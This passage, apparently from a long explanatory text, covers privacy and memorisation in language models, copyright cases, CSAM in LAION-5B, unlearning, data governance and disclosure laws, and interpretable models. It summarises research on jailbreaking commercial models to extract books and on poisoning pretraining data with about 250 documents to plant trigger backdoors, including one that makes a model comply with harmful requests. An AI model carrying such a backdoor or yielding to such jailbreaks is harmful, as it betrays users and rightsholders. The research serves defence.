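where the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter is σC. Google used a σ of about 0.61 and batches of roughly 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because a pattern that thousands of sequences share adds up, while the noise stays the same size. One person's address in one sequence doesn't add up and gets lost in the noise.

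### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data and found that it reproduced none of them, exactly or approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models showed some memorisation on the same kind of test. However, limiting memorisation made VaultGemma much less capable.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
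| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is a newer generation, so privacy doesn't explain the whole difference. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Lost knowledge is a bigger problem when a model makes false claims in its place. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims with another model. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles used for checking were written after it was trained. The checking model did not always agree with human judges, but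 in a smaller study of fine-tuned models, people also found more errors in the private one.

The noise is a plausible explanation. It spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model tends to fill gaps with invented details. A hospital that adopts such a model to protect its patients could end up with false statements in their records.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained small models on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, the models learned none of these facts, even when a fact appeared 900 times over the whole training run. VaultGemma has a stricter ε and evidently did learn some facts, so the number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact must depend heavily on the size of the dataset and the batches. The experiment is more relevant to companies that fine-tune on a small private dataset than to those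 that pretrain on the web.

### A secret in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee applies if someone posts a woman's home address on a forum and the post ends up in one training sequence. If the model would have had a one-in-a-million chance of giving her address without that sequence, its chance with the sequence is at most about 7.4 in a million.

Now suppose other users copy the address into four more posts, which end up in four more sequences. The limit applies once for each sequence, so the factor becomes e^(5×2), or about 22,000, and the chance could be as high as 2%. With ten copies, the formula no longer limits the chance at all. These are upper bounds, and the real chance may be far lower.

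The guarantee may not protect even an address that appears in only one document, because it counts repeated copies of the document as separate items, and Google's mixture could contain a document seven times. In this example, seven copies are enough to make the limit meaningless. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They also say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to whom. Developers can seldom tell this on the open web.

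Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on this weak point in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. They couldn't confirm that Google had trained on these passages, but some were strings of random-looking characters that a model could hardly have guessed. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, but it shows that Google's finding of zero memorisation depended on random sampling, which rarely turns up heavily repeated text.

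Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 simple requests for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can combine a common name with a plausible employer and match a real person by chance.

A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only in fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data, such as a bank's customer letters, but not data the model memorised in pretraining. Google warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

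### Recovering whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much they had memorised of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They chose half of the 200 at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to continue a passage word for word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which is trillions of times higher than the probabilities for text from books published after the models' training, apart from copyright notices and popular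 quotations.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B was a major exception. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time made up 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time made up 91%. Given the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. By contrast, no model had memorised as much as 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

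Commercial models have refusal training and filters that should prevent such copying. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, and their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of main run |
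|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. It also shows an extreme case. Most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less, although the researchers also extracted nearly all of *1984* from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since 4% of the book in the table is about 3,200 words.

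Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. All four models are now well over a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models resist extraction.

A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who has developed rival measures, thinks that figure is invalid. The study counted matches as short as five words and gave the models detailed summaries that could leak the original wording. It also pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, which for a typical book produces about 100 times the book's length in text. With that much text about the same events, some phrases will match by chance.

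The objection looks sound, particularly because the study didn't run the same test on books the models couldn't have seen. But it applies only to the headline percentage. Cooper accepts that the study also recovered genuine passages of hundreds of words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can expose a lot of memorised text.

### What the courts have decided

American cases mostly depend on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a $1.5 billion settlement won approval in July 2026, and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup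 had ruled against Anthropic only over the pirated library.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, Meta also won on fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each ruling depended on the evidence in its own case. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges found no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of the authors' books. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that there was little such evidence to find, at least for *Sandman Slim*, but a case about *Harry Potter* might have been very different.

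A German court dealt with memorisation more directly in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music rights organisation. It held that both the text a model reproduces and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

On September 29, 2026, a US federal appeals court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that Ross had trained a legal research tool on another company's editorial work. The tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Mills presents the ruling as a general rule against training wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. But the court specified that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content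 Fight*. It is still unclear how far the reasoning extends to language models, and in early November Williams (2026) described the wider question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

The consequences could be serious if other courts follow the German one. Cooper and colleagues point out that US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model. Their finding that memorisation varies enormously between books also makes it harder for authors to bring a class action, which requires similar claims.

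Under these rulings, where a company gets its data matters as much as how its model behaves. Buying the books would have avoided the problem that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, but a model can memorise a purchased book just as well as a pirated one.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of billions of online images and captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that, until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought these generators could produce sexual images of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and innocent photographs. Then the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, identified 3,226 suspected abuse images in the index, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child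 Sexual Abuse*.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline at once. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, after working with the Stanford group and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION checked the dataset's links against lists of suspected material and removed 2,236 links. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, praised the improvements.

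Checking against lists can find only images that someone has already identified, and it doesn't change models that developers have already trained on the old version of the dataset. Removing the images is still necessary, even if it affects a model's abilities, because possessing them is a crime and every copy harms the child again.

However, it doesn't stop a model from combining separate ideas. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would work. Law and ethics ruled out a direct test, so as a harmless substitute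 they checked whether a model trained without those pictures could still draw a child wearing glasses.

Pictures of children were difficult to filter. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 93.9% of them but wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. In a dataset of billions, the 6% of pictures of children that it missed would amount to millions.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and had human raters judge the results. The filtered models were worse at drawing a child with glasses, and the children they drew looked about seven years older. But a user of the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting a picture of a child with glasses. After further training on ordinary photographs of children, the filtered models took at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

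Creţu and colleagues tested whether a perfect filter would do better by using a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from a description. After further training on pictures of the character, it could draw it with or without glasses. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection when a company keeps its model closed and none when it publishes the weights.

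Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and the test models were much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers expect larger models to combine ideas more easily, which would make filtering even less effective. Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in the unfiltered data contained children.

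Developers could remove sexual content, instead of images of children, from the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that a program scored as highly explicit, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. Sexual content is also harder to define than images of children, so it is harder to filter thoroughly.

### Unlearning on request

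European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Once a company has found the relevant document in a dataset, deleting it is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

The most reliable way to remove an address from a model is to retrain the model without the document that contains it, but for a large model this costs far too much to do for each request. Even then, the model may learn the same address from another page. A company can instead block the address with an output filter or try unlearning.

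Tests can show that unlearning had an effect. If a model gave someone's address in 30 of 100 attempts before unlearning and in none afterwards, the company has reduced the risk for that kind of prompt. The company should also check that the model still answers questions about other people with the same name.

Such tests can't show that the information is gone. Cooper and colleagues found that models reproduced more memorised text when given a longer excerpt to continue, so a test with short prompts would have missed some of it. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but more intensive attempts recovered other passages. Further training can also undo unlearning, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. If the company has published the weights, older copies still contain whatever they memorised.

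A model that still gives a correct answer after an attempt to remove a document may have retained the document or inferred the answer from other information. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes telling memorisation from generalisation as an open research problem. The difference matters little to a person whose address the model reveals, but the company needs to know which explanation is right because deleting one document helps only if the model retained it.

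Developers might do better to prepare for deletion before training. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a method called Memorization Sinks, which activates a particular set of internal units in the model for each training sequence. Memorised material then tends to collect in those units, where a developer can remove it with less damage to the model's general language ability. This doesn't help with models already in use, for which a company can truthfully tell someone that it has deleted the document and that the model no longer gives the address in specified tests, but not that the address is gone from the model.

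## Records, permissions and access: how companies govern their data

Before a company can truthfully say that it has deleted a document, it has to find every copy and know which models learned from it. Data governance is the set of rules and records that lets a company answer five questions about any item in its data:

- Where did it come from?
- Who allowed its use, and for what purpose?
- Who can read or change it?
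- How long may the company keep it?
- Which models learned from it?

Provenance records where data came from. Data lineage also records every later copy and change, and which models trained on the data.

### One dataset from purchase to deletion

Suppose a software company is building a model that drafts replies to customer complaints, and buys 50,000 complaint letters from a retailer. A careful company would make a record at each step.

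| Date | Step | Record | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Purchase | Licence | The retailer permits training of customer-service models for two years and forbids resale |
| 9 March | Delivery | Datasheet | Letters from 2023 to 2025, in English, sent through a web form; software has removed the names |
| 16 March | Review | Approval | The privacy officer allows use in one model if staff also remove phone numbers |
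| 20 March | Cleaning | Version record | Version 2 has 48,700 letters; the record includes the file's fingerprint and the program that made the changes |
| From 1 April | Daily use | Access log | Six engineers may read the file and two may change it; the log lists each time they do |
| 15 April | Training | Lineage record | Version 2 went into Model A |
| 1 March 2028 | End of licence | Deletion record | Who deleted which versions and backups, and when |

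Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their properties and limits. A datasheet for these letters should include a warning, for instance, that they are a poor guide to how people complain by phone.

In June the retailer admits that it had no right to sell 400 of the letters. Staff find that the March cleaning had already removed 12 of them, and they delete the other 388 to make version 3. The lineage record shows that Model A was trained on version 2 and may have memorised some of those letters, so the company must decide whether to retrain it. Without that record, staff might clean the current file and never realise that a model in daily use was trained on an older version.

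Such records have limits. An access log can show that an engineer downloaded the file, but not what happened to the copy on her laptop. If the retailer lied about its right to sell the letters, the approval was based on false information.

Good documentation seems to be uncommon. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites earlier research which found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had a model card. A model card is a short document that describes how a model was made and how it should be used, and is much easier to write than a full lineage record.

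### Poisoned documents

Poor records also make it easier for someone to tamper with the data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a training set to make the finished model misbehave. The attacker may want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

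In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, and that their percentage of the training data hardly matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. That would make large models safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is an impractical amount of text to plant.

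The team pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran each set-up three times, which made 72 models in total. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

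The team detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not dilute the effect.

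The main experiment tested only a narrow and fairly harmless effect, making the model produce gibberish. The team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

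Souly and colleagues did produce a more dangerous backdoor, but through fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The team did not carry out a complete attack, from planting pages on the web to corrupting a finished commercial product.

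Even so, the result means that a nearly complete provenance check could miss such an attack. A dataset the size of the one for the largest models, 260 billion tokens, would contain 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. If a company verified the source of 99.9% of them, 260,000 would remain unverified, about a thousand times as many as the attack needed. Spot checks would hardly help either, because staff who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the attack's 250.

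Provenance records are more useful for narrowing down who could have planted poisoned data. A stored fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since someone approved it, and the company can use lineage records to identify which models to withdraw once it finds a poisoned source. But a page can have an accurate record of its origin and still contain poisoned text, particularly if anyone can edit it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. They also point out that the attacker must act first, which gives the company the advantage of inspecting both the data and the model afterwards.

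Checking every item is more realistic in fine-tuning. A company that buys a few thousand examples from a contractor can read all of them, and it should, since someone working for the contractor could have inserted a backdoor.

### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also keep track of where the data came from and check the data for bias.

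These rules don't apply yet. Many of them were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed them came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have separate safety laws, such as medical devices.

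The amending law also lets companies process sensitive data to deal with bias, if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. A lender can hardly tell whether its model treats an ethnic group unfairly without knowing which applicants belong to that group. A company may therefore need to hold more sensitive data to improve data quality, which makes access limits and deletion dates more important.

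The Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, so that people can enforce their copyright and privacy rights. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

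Providers fill in a template that the European Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". It covers public datasets, private and licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, and the steps taken to remove illegal content. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced the exact figures the group had proposed with these broad ranges.

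### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in nearly every field but reveals little. OpenAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and it didn't give the version. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", without naming any. Asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no.

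A photographer could learn from this summary that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and is designed to obey instructions on her website not to crawl it, which would help her keep future pictures out of the training data. She could not learn whether her existing pictures were already in the data, which she would need to know to enforce her rights.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, working with Gahntz of Mozilla, grade the summaries. In January 2026 they found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 other models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab couldn't find one.

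Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 checks for the grading. An evaluator gives each answer a full, half or zero mark, weighted by importance, and a second person verifies the result. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade on whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
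| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly supported projects that emphasize openness. Microsoft's document on Phi-4 ranked last. Its only answer to a question about whether public data had gone into the model was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft had intended the document as an EU summary.

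The summaries are vague partly because of the template. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that a 3-billion-parameter open model and the largest commercial systems fall in the same top category for amount of text. But the template also has a field for domain names, which companies have chosen not to use properly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. It also found that xAI's summary for its Grok model didn't mention child sexual abuse material in its section on removing illegal content.

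The grades call for some caution because the lab chose the weights itself and treats optional fields as compulsory. A company can therefore lose marks for leaving out information the law doesn't require. A company can also earn a high grade with few details if it uses only licensed data, as Bria AI did, because the template then requires much less.

More importantly, the lab can't check the documents it grades against the training data. Maynard points out that every answer is the company's own assertion, which no outsider confirms. The lab says the AI Office is investigating compliance, but no published audit has yet compared a summary with the data behind it. Some companies might struggle to pass such an audit. The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* point out that an accurate summary depends on good internal records, and a company that never kept them can't recreate them by filling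 in a form.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's system, for example by fine-tuning it, so a travel firm that does this for its public chatbot may have to publish a summary too.

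AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, although the state could probably use its unfair competition law against a company that ignores AB 2013. The law firm Davis+Gilbert found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published something by the deadline. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured than OpenAI's, which is short but touches on each of the 12 topics.

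OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs and gives the start of data collection as about 2018. But OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the collection period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else had archived, but neither document explains it.

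xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

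OpenAI's document is some evidence against xAI's argument, because a rival could learn almost nothing from it. But nobody knows whether California would accept so little detail if it enforced the law. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer about the limits of the state's power to demand information.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it unless the company discloses this. That is a good argument for disclosure in general, but documents like OpenAI's don't give that information. OpenAI says only that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets.

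### Staff and other companies' chatbots

Most companies that use AI didn't train the model and can't inspect its training data. Their data governance mainly concerns what they send to the model.

The simplest leak occurs when an employee pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot. In 2023 Samsung restricted such tools after staff pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. Most published figures on how common this is come from firms that sell software to prevent it, so they are weak evidence. Such software can recognise a card number by its pattern, but is much worse at recognising that an ordinary-looking paragraph describes a secret merger.

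Whether an AI company trains on the pasted text depends heavily on the type of account. OpenAI says in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it may train on the conversations of individuals who use products such as ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. A quick reader could miss this, because OpenAI ticked "no" on the form for data from interactions with the model itself and "yes" for data from its other products. It presumably ticked "no" because GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release. Contracts for business accounts usually rule out training by default, so a company gains a lot by giving staff an approved account instead of leaving them to use their own.

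A provider may keep conversations for a time even after a customer opts out of training, to investigate abuse or comply with the law. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. A company should therefore ask a provider separately whether it trains on the company's conversations, how long it stores them, and who can read them. Opting out also does little to remove what a model has already learned from earlier conversations.

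An assistant connected to a company's own files can reveal information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. The assistant searches the files for passages relevant to an employee's question, adds them to the prompt and writes an answer. If it searches with an administrator's access rights, a junior employee can ask what the directors earn and get an answer from a file she couldn't open. The search therefore has to use the employee's own access rights and check them each time she asks a question. If the assistant relies on a copy of the files that updates overnight, someone who loses access in the morning may still be able to get answers from those files all day.

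Even a correct check only enforces the permissions that exist, and many shared folders are open to more people than anyone intended. This may do little harm while nobody knows where to look, but an assistant can find a forgotten salary spreadsheet in seconds. A company should therefore review its permissions before it switches the assistant on. The review should include who can add files, since anyone who can put a false document in a searchable folder can influence the assistant's answers without poisoning any training data.

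Some companies fine-tune a model on their documents instead of letting it search them. They give up almost all access control, because they can't make what the model learned available to some employees and not others. Files that only some staff may read are therefore safer in a searchable store, where the company can change a permission or delete a file without retraining the model.

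## Models built to be explained

A company can keep perfect records of its training data and still be unable to tell a customer why its model refused her a loan. Some developers try to solve this by giving the model a structure that people can read. Others train whatever model predicts best and use a second program to explain its decisions.

### Four terms and one refused loan

A model is interpretable by design if people can read the reasons for its outputs from its own structure. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, which is different from how plausible it sounds. Transparency means disclosure, whether or not people can understand what is disclosed. A bank that publishes the billion parameters of a neural network is transparent, even though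 nobody can read the model. If the bank instead used a simple points system and kept it secret, the model would be interpretable but not transparent. "Explainability" is a looser word for being able to give reasons for an output, whether from the model's own structure or from a post-hoc method.

Researchers don't agree on what makes a model interpretable. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose calling a model interpretable to someone if that person, reasoning from the same facts in their own terms, would reach the same results. On this definition, interpretability depends on the person and comes in degrees. A loan officer might be able to follow a scorecard with ten questions but not one with a thousand.

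To build a scorecard, an analyst uses past loans to estimate how much each answer changes the odds of repayment, then converts the estimates into points. Suppose Ana applies for a loan at a bank with this invented scorecard and a pass mark of 130:

| Item | Points available | Ana | Average of applicants who just passed | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | None 60, one 35, more 10 | 35 | 47 | 12 |
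| Share of card limit in use | Under 30%: 50; 30–70%: 30; over 70%: 10 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Time with employer | Over 5 years 30, 1–5 years 20, under 1 year 10, left blank 45 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | Over 10 years 40, 3–10 years 25, under 3 years 10 | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Total | | 95 | 134 | 39 |

If every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, and applicants with 130 points repay 20 loans for every one they default on, the odds at 95 points are 20 / 2^(35/20), or about 6 to 1. Roughly one in seven applicants like Ana would default.

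The bank can find its reasons for refusing Ana by comparing her points with those of applicants who narrowly passed. The official commentary on US credit rules allows this method. The main reason is that she uses too much of her card limit, and the next is her late payment. The scorecard also shows that if she got her card use below 30% of the limit, she would gain 40 points and pass with 135.

Anyone who reads the table can also see a flaw in the third item, where leaving the question blank earns more points than 15 years in the same job. Perhaps branch staff used to skip the question for long-standing customers they trusted, so blanks went with good repayment in the past data. An online applicant can now exploit this, and Ana would have reached exactly 130 by not answering.

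In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and, in some versions, from pairs of inputs. A scorecard is a simple model of a similar kind.

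Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that combines the answers in ways nobody can follow, and adds a post-hoc method to explain its decisions. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two common methods, LIME and SHAP, change the inputs and measure how the output responds. This can go wrong even in a simple case. Say the network has in effect learned to refuse anyone who either uses over 70% of their card limit or has been in their job for under a year, and Ana fails on both counts. A method that changes one answer at a time will show no effect from either, because the other still triggers a refusal. SHAP does better because it also tests combinations and would divide the blame equally, but Ana still wouldn't learn that she has to fix both. An explanation of her refusal also wouldn't reveal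 the problem with blank answers, since she didn't leave one.

### Cynthia Rudin's argument

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument rests on three premises:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people need accurate reasons for it so that they can find and correct mistakes.
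2. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model can't be fully accurate.
3. For most of these decisions, a model that is interpretable by design can predict just as well.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for such a decision if an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

The first premise is plausible in lending and criminal justice. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. An unnoticed typing error in one of its many inputs can affect someone's freedom. The premise is weaker in medicine, where a patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that is easier to explain.

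Rudin defends the second premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right about 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are. This argument holds for simplified copies of a whole model, but not for every explanation of a single decision. The bank can rerun its neural network with Ana's card use set to 25% and see whether it accepts her, which shows exactly how the model responds to that one change.

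*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing the model or its input, and the change is of a kind the model met in training. Standard post-hoc methods often fail the second condition. For example, they may replace a word with a string of zeros, but the model's reaction to an input unlike anything it met in training reveals little about the word.

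Madsen and colleagues also point out that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same case. They raise this as an objection to post-hoc methods, but it applies to readable models too. The reasons Ana was given accurately describe how this scorecard rejected her, but another scorecard that predicts repayment equally well might have accepted her.

The third premise is the most disputed, because many researchers assume that readable models predict less well. Rudin replies that the difference in accuracy is usually small when the data is a table of meaningful facts. Her group built a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS. She also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. That is a reason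 to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

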